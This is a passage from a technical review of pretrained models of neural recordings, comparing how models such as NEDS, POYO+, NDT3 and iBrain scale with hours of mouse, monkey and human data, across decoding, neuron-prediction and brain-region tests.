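Architecture also made a difference. NDT2, which groups neurons into patches, improved between 1 and 10 sessions but gained little or nothing between 10 and 34. Zhang and colleagues suspect the causes are its long lists of tokens and its fixed patches of 128 neurons, which are poorly suited to sessions with 200 to 1,000 neurons. They did not test other patch sizes. Results at only three session counts cannot establish a power law, because a formula with a floor, a scale and an exponent has three free parameters and could fit them exactly.

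### Predicting activity and behavior together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale*, added behavioral data. Their model, NEDS, takes neural and behavioral tokens in one list. Hiding all the neural tokens trains it to predict spikes from behavior, or encoding. Hiding all the behavioral tokens trains it to predict behavior from spikes, or decoding. Two further masks hide random tokens, the first within one kind of data and the second across both. In tests on single sessions, leaving out the first halved the encoding score, from 0.20 to 0.10 bits per spike, and leaving out the second lowered R² for wheel speed from 0.57 to 0.50.

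By then the repeated-site dataset had grown to 83 mice. Zhang and colleagues pretrained NEDS and three other models on 74 sessions from 73 of the mice, then fine-tuned them on the remaining ten mice. In the next table, "block" means the side where the patch currently appears more often. Choice and block scores are accuracies, and wheel and whisker scores are R².

| Model | Pretraining sessions | Spikes from behavior (bits per spike) | Choice | Block | Wheel | Whiskers |
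|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDS | none | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| NEDS | 74 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| POYO+ | 74 | – | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| NDT2 | 74 | – | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Linear | 74 | – | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Pretraining improved every NEDS score. But on wheel speed, NEDS trained on a single session already beat the other models trained on 74 sessions, which means much of its lead there doesn't come from the number of mice. POYO+ was also at some disadvantage because it trained only on windows around trials and without the random time shifts that normally add variety to its data.

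Two data sizes are too few to show how performance changes with the amount of data. The gain from 0.20 to 0.27 bits per spike also reflects both more data and a bigger model, because the network grew from 3 million to 12 million shared parameters along with the data. The larger size helps only with more recordings, since a network of that size trained on a single session overfitted and reached 0.09 bits per spike. Matrices specific to each session bring the total to 150 million parameters.

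The data amount to about 5,000 neuron-hours if we count each neuron only for the time its own recording lasted. Zhang and colleagues report 14 hours and roughly 400,000 neuron-hours, which is about what one gets by multiplying all 27,380 neurons by all 14 hours. But each neuron appears only in its own session, which supplies about ten minutes of trials.

NEDS's learned weights also contain information about which brain region each neuron is in, although the model was trained without region labels. Each neuron has one row in the matrix that feeds its activity into the network and another in the matrix that produces its predicted rate. Zhang and colleagues joined the two rows and trained a linear classifier to predict which of five brain regions the neuron was in. It was right 83% of the time, and less often when the rows came from models trained on single sessions. They split the neurons at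 random, so the classifier was trained and tested on neurons from the same ten mice. The result therefore doesn't show that a classifier trained on some mice could identify the regions of neurons in another mouse.

### Decoding behavior in 13 new mice

*BrainWideBench* runs the same tests on these models and several others, using the Brainwide Map. The pretraining pool contains 423 sessions and 561 hours from 126 mice, and the test set has 29 sessions from 13 other mice. Andre and colleagues chose ten of the 13 from the 28 mice whose sessions had all passed quality checks, aiming to cover many brain regions, and added three with rare recordings from the cerebellum. Scores might be lower on mice with poorer recordings.

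The spike-sorting software found about 611,000 units in the 452 sessions, but only 67,160, or 11%, passed strict checks. Andre and colleagues used all units for decoding behavior, since a decoder can learn to ignore the noisy ones, and only the units that passed for the other tests. The unfiltered pretraining data comes to 101 million tokens for a model that uses one token per time bin, 19 billion for one that uses a token per spike, and 138 billion for one that uses a token per unit per time bin.

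The main pretrained networks had about 10 million shared parameters each. The single-session baselines were tuned separately for every session and task, with 50 or 100 combinations of settings tried each time. Without this tuning, the comparison would make pretraining look better than it is.

The first of the three task suites covers eight behavioral variables in one-second windows. The training part of a test session has only about 270 such windows on average. The score is R² for whisker movement, wheel speed and paw speed. For licking, which comes in discrete events, it is D², the counterpart of R² for counts:

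D² = 1 − (L_model − L_perfect) / (L_average − L_perfect)

Here L_model is the model's Poisson loss, L_perfect is the loss of a model that predicts every count exactly, and L_average is the loss of a model that always predicts the average rate. The metric for reward, choice and contrast is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category. Guessing would score 0.5 for reward and choice and 0.2 for the five levels of contrast.

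The next table includes CEBRA, which learns a compact description of neural activity by contrasting moments with similar and different behavior. POSSM is related to POYO and is built around a recurrent network, and NDT-Stitch is NDT with stitching layers. A lower mean rank is better.

| Model | Licks | Whiskers | Wheel | Right paw | Left paw | Reward | Choice | Contrast | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
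| *Single session* | | | | | | | | | |
| Linear | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.813 | 0.614 | 0.219 | 7.73 |
| Small feedforward network | 0.348 | 0.268 | 0.329 | 0.157 | 0.135 | 0.877 | 0.636 | 0.224 | 5.46 |
| Recurrent network | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.300 | 0.214 | 0.176 | 0.885 | 0.644 | 0.214 | 3.96 |
| Convolutional network | 0.549 | 0.389 | 0.330 | 0.225 | 0.194 | 0.887 | 0.621 | 0.205 | 3.74 |
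| CEBRA | 0.327 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.780 | 0.521 | 0.198 | 7.44 |
| NDT | 0.314 | 0.303 | 0.212 | 0.163 | 0.127 | 0.871 | 0.616 | 0.208 | 6.80 |
| POYO | 0.559 | 0.291 | 0.300 | 0.195 | 0.136 | 0.882 | 0.630 | 0.224 | 4.80 |
| *Pretrained on 126 mice* | | | | | | | | | |
| POYO+ | 0.678 | 0.380 | 0.362 | 0.249 | 0.200 | 0.898 | 0.689 | 0.267 | 2.53 |
| POSSM | 0.661 | 0.351 | 0.355 | 0.237 | 0.175 | 0.887 | 0.662 | 0.220 | 3.18 |
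| NDT-Stitch | 0.525 | 0.384 | 0.310 | 0.219 | 0.172 | 0.863 | 0.674 | 0.229 | 3.58 |
| MtM | 0.469 | 0.362 | 0.323 | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.874 | 0.646 | 0.213 | 4.05 |

POYO+ has the best score on seven of the eight variables. POYO+ and POSSM, the models with the two best ranks, learned to decode these variables during pretraining, while NDT-Stitch and MtM learned only to reconstruct spikes. NDT-Stitch still did much better than NDT trained on one session, so some of what it learned from other mice was useful for decoding behavior.

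The size of the gain depends on the baseline. For whisker movement, POYO+ scores 0.380 against 0.291 for the single-session POYO, a large improvement, but a convolutional network trained on the new session alone scores 0.389. MtM, pretrained on 126 mice, ranks slightly below both the convolutional and the recurrent network. In the July 2026 thesis *Learning representations under data heterogeneity*, Zhang concludes that self-supervised pretraining consistently outperforms task-specific models on new datasets with little labelled data. These scores support the weaker claim that pretraining beats the same kind of network without it, but not always the best small network that a thorough search can find. That search is laborious, though, and the pretrained models needed much less tuning for each session.

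In a smaller experiment, Andre and colleagues pretrained POYO on the same 126 mice to predict one variable at a time. This version slightly outperformed POYO+ on licking, scoring 0.680 against 0.664. On choice it scored 0.497, which is no better than guessing and worse than the 0.633 scored by a POYO trained only on the new session. POYO+ scored 0.719. They suggest that continuous variables, which supply a target at every time step, help the network learn features that it can't learn from one label per trial.

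Andre and colleagues left two well-known models, NDT2 and NEDS, out of the main comparison because both performed close to a linear decoder. NEDS scored 0.068 for wheel speed and 0.659 for reward, while the linear model scored 0.234 and 0.833. Zhang and several other creators of NEDS also worked on the benchmark, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the low scores. Compared with the original NEDS evaluation, the benchmark used windows half as long and eight variables instead of four, and models had to decode the last part of a session after training on the first. NEDS's scores fell between the validation trials and the later test trials, which suggests that changes during the session hurt its performance. Its earlier advantage over POYO+ may therefore hold only under narrow conditions.

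### Predicting the activity of new neurons

The second task suite has two tests. In co-smoothing, the model predicts the activity of a hidden tenth of the neurons from the rest. In forecasting, it predicts activity in the last 200 milliseconds of a one-second window. LFADS is an older recurrent network that treats population activity as the output of a dynamical system with a few variables. The linear models use regression to predict the hidden neurons from the visible ones in co-smoothing, and each neuron's future activity from its own past in forecasting.

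| Model | Co-smoothing, D² | Co-smoothing, bits per spike | Forecasting, D² | Forecasting, bits per spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single session* | | | | |
| Linear | 0.112 | 0.304 | 0.108 | 0.253 |
| Autoencoder | 0.088 | 0.200 | 0.037 | 0.065 |
| LFADS | 0.176 | 0.421 | 0.144 | 0.325 |
| NDT | 0.132 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.343 |
| *Pretrained on 126 mice* | | | | |
| NDT-Stitch | 0.157 | 0.369 | 0.177 | 0.384 |
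| MtM | 0.191 | 0.459 | 0.131 | 0.288 |

In Andre and colleagues' results, a pretrained model has the best score on each test. However, LFADS, trained on one session, is better than NDT-Stitch at co-smoothing, and both LFADS and the single-session NDT are better than MtM at forecasting. The results are therefore less uniform than the paper's statement that the pretrained models beat the single-session ones on every measure.

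MtM does best on tests that most resemble its training. Most of its training steps hid neurons or brain regions, and far fewer hid future activity. NDT-Stitch was trained only to fill in missing time bins, and it forecasts best, even though in pretraining it could use activity from after the gap, which is unavailable in the forecasting test. In the 2024 results on the repeated-site dataset, by contrast, MtM predicted future activity slightly better than a network trained with time-bin masks. The mix of masks, the mice and the brain regions all changed between the two studies, so it is hard to tell which change reversed the ranking.

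### Locating neurons in the brain

In the third suite, a classifier assigns each neuron to one of ten broad brain regions, such as the thalamus or the hippocampus. It is trained on neurons from the 126 pretraining mice and then classifies neurons from the 13 new mice without using any region labels from them. The 83% result for NEDS did not include this kind of test across animals. Performance is measured by the F1 score averaged over regions, which combines the share of a region's neurons that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that region that are correct. Random guessing would score at most about 0.1. The next table shows results for a linear classifier, first for each neuron separately and then after averaging the predictions for neighbouring neurons on the probe.

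| Method | What it learned from | Single neurons | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| POYO+ | Behavior | 0.099 | 0.072 |
| POSSM | Behavior | 0.103 | 0.104 |
| NDT-Stitch | Hidden time bins | 0.136 | 0.155 |
| MtM | Hidden neurons, regions and time bins | 0.137 | 0.159 |
| Spike intervals | No training | 0.263 | 0.355 |
| LOLCAT | Region labels | 0.359 | 0.473 |
| NEMO | Spike shape and timing | 0.447 | 0.579 |
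| NuCLR | Identity of each neuron over time | 0.616 | 0.654 |

POYO+, the best decoder of behavior, does no better than random guessing here at identifying a neuron's region. A simple histogram of the intervals between a neuron's spikes contains far more usable information about its region than the embedding POYO+ learns for it. This may be because POYO+ has to fit embeddings for new neurons by further training on each new session, and nothing in the loss requires neurons from the same region to have similar embeddings in different mice. The new embeddings were also nearly four times shorter on average than those from pretraining, and Andre and colleagues had to rescale them before the test.

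NuCLR computes each neuron's vector from the activity of the population, with no weights specific to a session. During pretraining it receives two stretches of the same recording from different times. Its loss is low when the two vectors for the same neuron are similar and the vectors for different neurons on the same probe are dissimilar. This requires it to find lasting features of a neuron's firing, which are similar across mice for neurons in the same region. NuCLR performs unevenly across regions, with an F1 of 0.95 for the thalamus but 0.20 for the striatum and nearby nuclei deep in the forebrain when neighbours are included.

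However, training a model on the same task it is tested on doesn't always give the best results. LOLCAT was trained directly on region labels but did worse than NEMO and NuCLR, whose losses don't use them. Andre and colleagues did use the labels to decide when to stop training NEMO, though.

### What it means for a model to scale

*BrainWideBench* compares pretraining on 126 mice with no pretraining, and the NEDS study also compares only two amounts of data. Of these studies, only the MtM study tests more than two amounts, and its results improve at different rates depending on the score used. Compared with training on the target session alone, pretraining on 34 other sessions raised the score for predicting future activity by 64%, the score for predicting neurons from the rest of the population by 11%, and R² for whisker movement by about 1%. These percentages are only roughly comparable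 because the scores have different scales, but no single exponent could describe all three.

A flat curve is also ambiguous. MtM's accuracy for choice stopped improving after 10 sessions, which could mean that the recordings contain no more information about the choice or, equally, that training on spike reconstruction does little to make a network learn about choices. In the benchmark, POYO+, which decodes behavior during pretraining, scored 0.689 for choice, compared with 0.646 for MtM on the same test sessions. This lends some support to the second explanation, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in more than their objective.

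The claim that a model scales is therefore incomplete without the training objective, the test and the baseline. Andre and colleagues also point to emerging evidence that differences between sessions and animals limit how much additional recordings help. Forecasting how many recordings an ability would require takes a curve showing how that ability improves with more recordings, or evidence that it improves along with a score researchers have already measured. Such evidence is needed because POYO+ led in decoding behavior, yet its embeddings failed to separate the thalamus from the cortex in a new mouse.

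## Adding hours of motor cortex recordings

More curves of this kind exist for the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface that controls movement, than for any other brain area. Many laboratories record there with the same type of electrode array, and a decoder's output, such as hand velocity, is easy to score. The largest pooled datasets grew from about a hundred hours of recordings in 2023 to several thousand in 2026. Scores rose far less steeply, and some of the increase had causes other than the extra hours.

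Many of the tests use one of two reaching tasks. In centre-out reaching, a monkey moves its hand from the middle of the workspace to one of eight fixed targets and back. In random-target reaching, new targets keep appearing in unpredictable places, so the movements vary more and are harder to decode.

### The first hundred hours

In 2023, Ye and colleagues pretrained NDT2 on a small dataset of about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of recordings from one of three sources: other sessions with the same monkey, a second monkey doing the same task, or different tasks. After fine-tuning on five minutes of a new session, NDT2 decoded hand velocity better with pretraining data from any of these sources than with none.

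The effects of different sources of pretraining data diverged as the amount of data grew. A model pretrained on the same monkey's other sessions and fine-tuned on only 100 seconds of the new session predicted hidden spikes about as well as a model trained from scratch on 1,000 seconds. With the same fine-tuning, models pretrained on data from other monkeys or other tasks never did better than a model trained from scratch on about 400 seconds, however much data the researchers added.

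Azabou and colleagues compared one POYO model, trained on 100 sessions from three monkeys, with separate models trained on each session. The joint model raised the average R² from 0.935 to 0.951 for centre-out reaching and from 0.840 to 0.874 for random targets. Unexplained variance, 1 − R², therefore fell by about a quarter in the first task and a fifth in the second. These scores are for held-out trials, which are the easiest kind of test.

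Two later studies tested transfer to the same new animal, monkey T. In *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025) pretrained POYO and their own model, POSSM, on 140 sessions. POSSM's recurrent network processes spikes in 50-millisecond steps, which makes it fast enough for live use. In *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding*, Mentzelopoulos, Asmanis and colleagues (2025) pretrained their model, Spikachu, on 99 sessions from three monkeys, over 40 hours in all. Spikachu consists mostly of artificial neurons that exchange spikes, and it should need little energy in an implant.

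The next table gives R² on monkey T, with six sessions for each task. The POSSM row shows the version with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network. The two studies prepared and scored the sessions differently, so Spikachu's scores are not comparable with those of the other two models.

| Model | Centre-out, from scratch | Centre-out, pretrained | Random targets, from scratch | Random targets, pretrained |
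|---|---|---|---|---|
| POYO | 0.871 | 0.886 | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| POSSM | 0.886 | 0.902 | 0.769 | 0.772 |
| Spikachu | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Pretraining helped every time, but by 0.02 or less except for POYO on random targets, where the from-scratch score was low. On that task, POSSM trained on a single session did better than POYO pretrained on 140, so architecture mattered at least as much as the extra recordings. Architecture also mattered on a session from a laboratory outside the pool, where pretraining raised POYO's score from 0.50 to 0.87, but an ordinary GRU trained on that session alone reached 0.81.

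Mentzelopoulos and colleagues also pretrained Spikachu on 20, 49 and 75 sessions. Its advantage over models trained from scratch grew with the number of sessions, both for new sessions from the three monkeys in the pool and for monkey T. They kept the network the same size throughout, so the trend is not due to model size. Pretraining did not improve the scores on two recordings from other laboratories, where the model pretrained on all 99 sessions scored 0.56 and 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.79 from scratch. However, the pretrained model learned those tasks in less than half the training time.

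### From 200 to 2,000 hours

The most thorough study of data and model size in motor cortex is *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* by Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025). They trained a model called NDT3 on what they describe as 2,000 hours of spikes and behavior from over 30 monkeys and humans. The preprint gives a more precise figure of about 1,750 hours, or 1 billion neural tokens, which is roughly 160 tokens a second. With the same 32-channel patches and 20-millisecond bins as NDT2, the average recording fills about three tokens per bin, enough for about 100 channels.

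NDT3 places neural and behavioral tokens in one stream and learns to predict each token from the earlier ones. In monkeys, the behavioral tokens come from sensors that measure limb position, limb force or the electrical activity of muscles. Most of the human participants cannot make the movements, so their behavioral tokens describe the movements a computer cued them to attempt or imagine. During testing, the researchers blank out the behavioral tokens, so the model has to predict behavior from spikes alone.

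The researchers built one version with 45 million parameters and another with 350 million, and pretrained them on amounts of data ranging from 1.5 hours to the full corpus. Their first test set consisted of reaching sessions, mainly from one monkey. Every model's pretraining data included 1.5 hours from those sessions. Adding 200 hours from ten other monkeys didn't improve performance over the 1.5 hours alone, while adding 200 hours from the test monkey improved it slightly. When they expanded the pool to 2,000 hours, the 45-million-parameter model got worse. The larger model did not, but it did no better than a model given 200 hours from the test monkey.

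One explanation is interference between recordings, since a small network has to divide its capacity among many kinds, most of which have little to do with the test. If so, more data can worsen performance unless the network grows too. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models, by contrast, extra data always lowers the loss, even with a fixed number of parameters. But that formula assumes the extra text comes from the same mixture as the test text, whereas here the extra hours came from other animals and tasks.

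The second set of tests is closer to how people would use such a model. Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues fine-tuned NDT3 on eight datasets, four from monkeys and four from humans, and varied how much of each dataset the model could use. They trained over 2,000 models across the resulting 31 settings. They compared NDT3 with NDT2 and with a Wiener filter, a standard linear decoder that uses a short history of spikes.

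On average, even NDT3 trained from scratch beat both of these. Pretraining on 1.5 hours improved it, and with 45 million parameters the average kept rising up to 200 hours but not from there to 2,000. The 350-million-parameter model did improve with the full 2,000 hours and had the best average of all. Its lead was statistically significant over every other pretrained version except the model of the same size pretrained on 200 hours. No other pair of pretrained versions differed significantly. These results best support the conclusion that a larger model with more data beats a smaller one. They are only weak evidence that increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 hours contributed to this.

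Two features of the design weaken the evidence further. The models pretrained on less than 2,000 hours had no data from any test subject, whereas the training data for the 2,000-hour models could include other recordings of some of the people in the human tests. This favours the larger corpus, yet the gain still fell short of significance. The 31 settings also come from only eight datasets, and results from the same dataset tend to rise and fall together, so they provide less independent evidence than 31 unrelated results would. Still, a test of this size could easily miss a small but real average improvement.

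The average also hides large differences between tasks. In one dataset, a person attempted to move two cursors at once, one with each hand. No NDT3 model had seen this person's recordings before fine-tuning, but at every amount of target data, performance improved with more pretraining data, up to 2,000 hours with the larger model. In another dataset, a monkey reached for random targets at its own pace, and a model trained from scratch was competitive throughout.

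Training on larger pools also takes much more computing. Pretraining the 45-million-parameter model on 200 hours of recordings took 480 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The large model took 20,000 hours with the full corpus.

### How much target data replaces pretraining

An alternative to pretraining, where possible, is to record more data from the target animal or person. NDT3's advantage from pretraining over training from scratch disappeared once the model had about 1.5 hours of target data. Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues note that this much data could be collected in a few sessions, and they call the benefit of pretraining relatively weak compared with that seen in image and language models. Ye and colleagues had earlier found a similar limit for NDT2, whose pretrained and from-scratch versions converged at 50 minutes of data.

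A noise ceiling doesn't explain this pattern, because NDT3's scores kept rising as the researchers added target data beyond 1.5 hours. If 1.5 hours had been enough to extract all the information about movement in the spikes, no extra data of any kind could have helped. The added target data therefore provided useful information that the model hadn't gained from the pool of other recordings.

A further test compared adding sessions from the same monkey with adding sessions from a different one. The researchers fine-tuned NDT3 on one minute of a target session plus these other recordings. More sessions from the same monkey helped a great deal, even after pretraining on the full corpus. Sessions from a different monkey doing the same task helped a model trained from scratch, but not a pretrained one. Pretraining had apparently already taught NDT3 what it could learn about one monkey from another's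 recordings. The model also performed poorly when the researchers shuffled its input channels or tested directions of movement missing from the fine-tuning data, so the limited transfer between monkeys may be partly due to the method.

Where pretraining helped, the benefit was fairly robust. It persisted when the test recordings were made an hour later, when the monkey's hand started from a different place, and when a spring resisted its fingers. Pretraining also helped in brain areas outside the motor cortex. The gain was large in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, and smaller in areas involved in eye movements. These gains are hard to interpret, because NDT3 may have learned either something general about neurons or patterns that experiments share, such as the timing of trials.

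### Beyond 2,000 hours

Chen, Wang and Yue (2026), in *iBrain*, reached 7,160 hours by combining 3,209 hours of spikes with 3,950 hours of intracranial EEG, in which larger electrodes on or inside the brain pick up the summed electrical fields of many neurons. Each kind of signal passes through its own small encoder and then through a shared transformer, which learns to reconstruct hidden pieces of the recording.

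Models pretrained on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 7,160 hours of recordings were fine-tuned on two monkey datasets. R² rose with each increase in pretraining hours, from 0.882 to 0.914 for reaching through a virtual maze, and from 0.887 to 0.903 for a somatosensory cortex dataset in which a device sometimes bumped the monkey's arm. The gains became smaller beyond 2,000 hours.

If 1 − R² followed a power law with no floor, the first and last points would give exponents of about 0.12 for the maze and 0.06 for the bumps. Each doubling of the data would then remove about 8% of the remaining error for the maze and 4% for the bumps, and halving the maze error would take more than 300 times as much data. Some of the error is surely noise that no decoder could remove, so the removable part may be shrinking faster. But the flattening after 2,000 hours suggests that the next doubling would reduce the error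 by less than the average one did.

A comparison within the study casts doubt on how much the extra spikes contributed. Trained on all 3,209 hours of spikes but no intracranial EEG, iBrain scored 0.89 on both datasets. Trained on the 500-hour mixture, half of it spikes, it had scored 0.882 and 0.887. Without the EEG, nearly thirteen times as many hours of spikes improved the scores by at most 0.01. Adding the EEG raised them to 0.91 and 0.90. For the maze, most of the gain along the curve may therefore come from the EEG.

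Labelled data from the target session again improved R² more per hour than pretraining data did. In the bump task, fine-tuning on all the available trials instead of half of them raised R² from 0.860 to 0.903. This gain of 0.043 is nearly three times the gain from the fourteenfold increase in pretraining data. In the maze task, the same doubling of trials added 0.018, about half the gain from the larger pretraining pool.

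Chen and colleagues suspect that many of the hours are redundant, because long recordings of the same subject doing the same thing add little variety. iBrain's improvement may also have begun to level off because its network is small. Its transformer has six layers with a width of 256, or about 6 million parameters, a small fraction of even the smaller NDT3. NDT3 benefited from 2,000 hours only with 350 million parameters. If the same holds for iBrain, a larger network might have kept improving.

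### From monkeys to people

Far more recordings exist from monkeys than from people, since few people have electrode arrays in their brains. A clinical decoder would benefit greatly if monkey data could replace human data. Results conflict, mainly because researchers have not all compared monkey data with the same alternative.

Ye and colleagues tested NDT2 on two people with spinal cord injuries who attempted to move a cursor. Pretrained on human recordings alone, the model reached an R² of 0.50 for one person and 0.52 for the other. Adding monkey recordings lowered the scores to 0.49 and 0.47. The human recordings already included many sessions from the same two people, so the model had data much more relevant than the monkey recordings.

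Ryoo and colleagues pretrained POSSM only on recordings from monkeys, then fine-tuned it to recognise letters and lines that a paralysed man imagined writing. They trained three versions with different recurrent parts.

| Version | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy after pretraining on monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Mamba | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| GRU | 95.8% | 97.3% |

For the S4D version, the error rate fell from 7.9% to 2.3%. Some of this improvement reflects a weak starting point, because a plain S4D network without POSSM's spike encoder reached 95.5% accuracy from scratch. The GRU version started with the highest accuracy and gained only 1.4 percentage points. All three versions improved, as did POYO, which rose from 94.9% to 95.8%. Reaching for targets and imagining letters are quite different tasks, so whatever carried over must be fairly general, perhaps something as basic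 as how to combine noisy spikes from many channels over time.

In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) pretrained a transformer called BIT on 98 hours of human recordings and 269 hours of monkey recordings, then trained it to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. A language model assembled the phonemes into sentences. On a public benchmark of recordings from one paralysed person attempting to speak, BIT got 6.35% of words wrong, compared with 7.98% for the best earlier single model, a transformer without large-scale pretraining. The two systems also differ in other ways, so pretraining may not account for the whole improvement.

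Pretraining had a much larger effect on imagined speech than on attempted speech. The two participants had supplied only 500 and 712 imagined sentences, compared with over 10,000 attempted sentences each. On imagined speech, the pretrained models made 39% to 45% fewer word errors than the same transformer trained from scratch. Zhang, He and colleagues report that the human data helped more than the monkey data, although there was far less of it. They attribute this to the tasks, since the human recordings included speech and handwriting while the monkeys mostly reached for things. The human data also included recordings from the two test participants, which probably contributed.

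All of these scores come from recordings that researchers analysed afterwards. Live control can turn out differently, because the user sees the cursor move and reacts to it. In Ye and colleagues' pilot with one implanted person, NDT2 worked on new days without any recalibration, while a linear decoder sometimes failed completely. But once both had labelled data from the same day, the linear decoder seemed to give better control. NDT2 tended to move the cursor in bursts, perhaps because its training data consisted of quick, separate reaches.

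### Pretraining on movement alone

A movement decoder has to learn how spikes relate to movement and how hands normally move. For example, a hand can't jump from one place to another, and its velocity at one moment constrains its velocity at the next. The decoder can learn these regularities without data from electrodes, so *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* tests whether cheap recordings of movement can replace some of the expensive recordings of neurons.

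The model, BEEMO, has a behavior decoder that learns to forecast movement from earlier movement. When spikes are available, a neural encoder, taken from either POYO or a modified NDT, compresses them into latents that the decoder uses through cross-attention. Training batches can mix sessions that have both spikes and movement with sessions that have only movement. The training procedure randomly hides the earlier movement from the decoder so that it learns to rely on spikes. This step is essential because the model receives only spikes during testing. Without it, BEEMO did worse than ordinary POYO and NDT.

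The researchers pretrained models on centre-out reaching and tested them on monkeys that were not in the pretraining data. The full set of recordings with both spikes and movement had 105 sessions, about 22.5 hours. Adding 6.5 hours of movement data without spikes raised R² for random-target reaching from 0.750 to 0.761 with the POYO encoder and from 0.760 to 0.773 with the NDT encoder. In another experiment, they kept all the movement data but used the spikes from only some of the sessions. With spikes from 32 sessions, about 7 hours, BEEMO matched the ordinary models trained on all 105.

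BEEMO was pretrained on movement data alone and trained on spikes only from the target session. With the POYO encoder, it matched and sometimes outperformed an ordinary POYO pretrained on 32 sessions of spikes and movement. So when other motor cortex decoders improve with more sessions of paired spikes and movement, part of the improvement may come from learning more about arm movements, which a camera could record, rather than about neurons.

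The saving has limits. The kind of movement matters, since 2.5 hours of the wrist task that the researchers wanted to decode raised the NDT version's score more than a larger amount of centre-out reaching did. The method also needs measurable behavior, so it offers little help with decoding a decision or a memory. A GRU trained only on the target session scored 0.784 on random targets, higher than every pretrained model in the study, when 100 combinations of settings were tried for each session.

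### Comparing the gains

The next table lists the eight models by amount of pretraining data. POYO and POSSM share a row because they used the same 140 sessions, roughly 100 hours. The gain for BEEMO is the effect of adding movement data. The gain for iBrain is relative to 500 hours of pretraining, and the gains for the other R² scores are relative to training from scratch.

| Model | Pretraining data | Subjects | Parameters | Test | Gain |
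|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDT2 | 5.5 hours | 1 monkey | 3M | Hidden spikes in a new session, 100 seconds of target data | Worth about 900 more seconds of target data |
| BEEMO (NDT encoder) | 22.5 hours, plus 6.5 of movement only | Monkeys | – | Random targets, new monkeys | R² 0.760 to 0.773 |
| Spikachu | Over 40 hours | 3 monkeys | Under 4M | Random targets, new monkey | R² 0.66 to 0.68 |
| POYO / POSSM | Roughly 100 hours | Monkeys | 13M / 8M | Random targets, new monkey | R² 0.716 to 0.759 / 0.769 to 0.772 |
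| BIT | 367 hours | Humans and monkeys | – | Imagined speech, 2 people | 39–45% fewer word errors |
| NDT3 | 1,750 hours | Over 30 monkeys and humans | 350M | 31 settings | Best average, but not significantly better than with 200 hours |
| iBrain | 7,160 hours, over half of it EEG | Humans and animals | About 6M | Maze reaching | R² 0.882 to 0.914 |

The gains do not increase steadily with the hours, and they can't be fitted with a curve because the tests and baselines differ from row to row. The amount of target data explains the pattern better. NDT2 and BIT had the most impressive results, with target data of 100 seconds from a new session and a few hundred imagined sentences, respectively. With an hour or two of target data, even NDT3's enormous pretraining pool made little difference. Pretraining can therefore be very useful for a paralysed person who wants a decoder to work on the first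 day, but these results give less reason to hope that recordings from thousands of other brains will eventually reveal what a long recording of one brain does not.

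## A shared core and separate readouts in visual cortex

Recordings from the visual cortex are easier to pool than recordings from the motor cortex because researchers choose the input. A movement decoder takes neural activity as its input, so it needs embeddings, patches or stitching matrices before it can accept neurons from a new session. A model of visual responses predicts neural activity from the film that the mouse is watching. The film has the same format for every mouse, so only the model's outputs are specific to particular neurons.

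Most of these models have two parts. The core is a network that converts the film into visual features, using the same weights for all neurons. The readout is a small set of weights for each neuron that combines the features into a prediction of that neuron's activity. Training adjusts the core using the prediction errors for all neurons, and each readout using only the errors for its own neuron.

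### What a neuron responds to and where

The core usually contains convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. One filter might respond to vertical edges and another to dark spots. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a map called a channel. Suppose a core produces 64 channels, each a 30 × 30 grid, for a total of 57,600 numbers. If each neuron's readout had a separate weight for every number, a recording of 8,000 neurons would require about 461 million weights. In many experiments the mouse sees only a few thousand images, far too few to determine even one neuron's 57,600 weights.

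Klindt and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, gave each neuron one weight for each position and one for each channel. The readout weight for a given position and channel is the product of the two, so the example needs only 900 + 64 = 964 numbers per neuron. They tested this on three recordings from sedated mice, made in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The recordings had 55 to 103 neurons each and 1,260 to 1,800 training images. The average score was 0.50, compared with 0.43 for a network with a full set of readout weights.

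Readouts have since become even smaller. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (Du et al.) replaces the map of positions with one list of weights for columns and another for rows. Other models learn a single point in the visual field for each neuron, which is reasonable because a V1 neuron responds to only a small part of it.

| Readout | Numbers per neuron | Numbers for 8,000 neurons |
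|---|---|---|
| A weight for every position and channel | 57,600 | 461 million |
| A map of positions and a list of channels | 964 | 7.7 million |
| Lists of columns, rows and channels | 124 | 1.0 million |
| One point and a list of channels | 66 | 0.5 million |

A small readout can't do much computation of its own, so the core has to learn everything complicated about how neurons respond. Lurz and colleagues (2021) designed such a readout in *Generalization in data-driven models of primary visual cortex* to test whether features learned from some mice would also describe the visual cortex of others. A core trained on thousands of neurons from several animals predicted the responses of a new mouse's neurons 12% better than a network trained directly on that mouse, and it needed only 40% as much data from the new mouse to match that network.

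### A digital twin from eight mice

Lurz and colleagues used still images. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, extended the design to films, and to mice that could run on a treadmill and move their eyes while watching. They call the model of one mouse's visual cortex a "digital twin". It is much narrower than an embodied digital twin, since it predicts how neurons respond to what the mouse sees and does not choose actions.

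The model has four modules:

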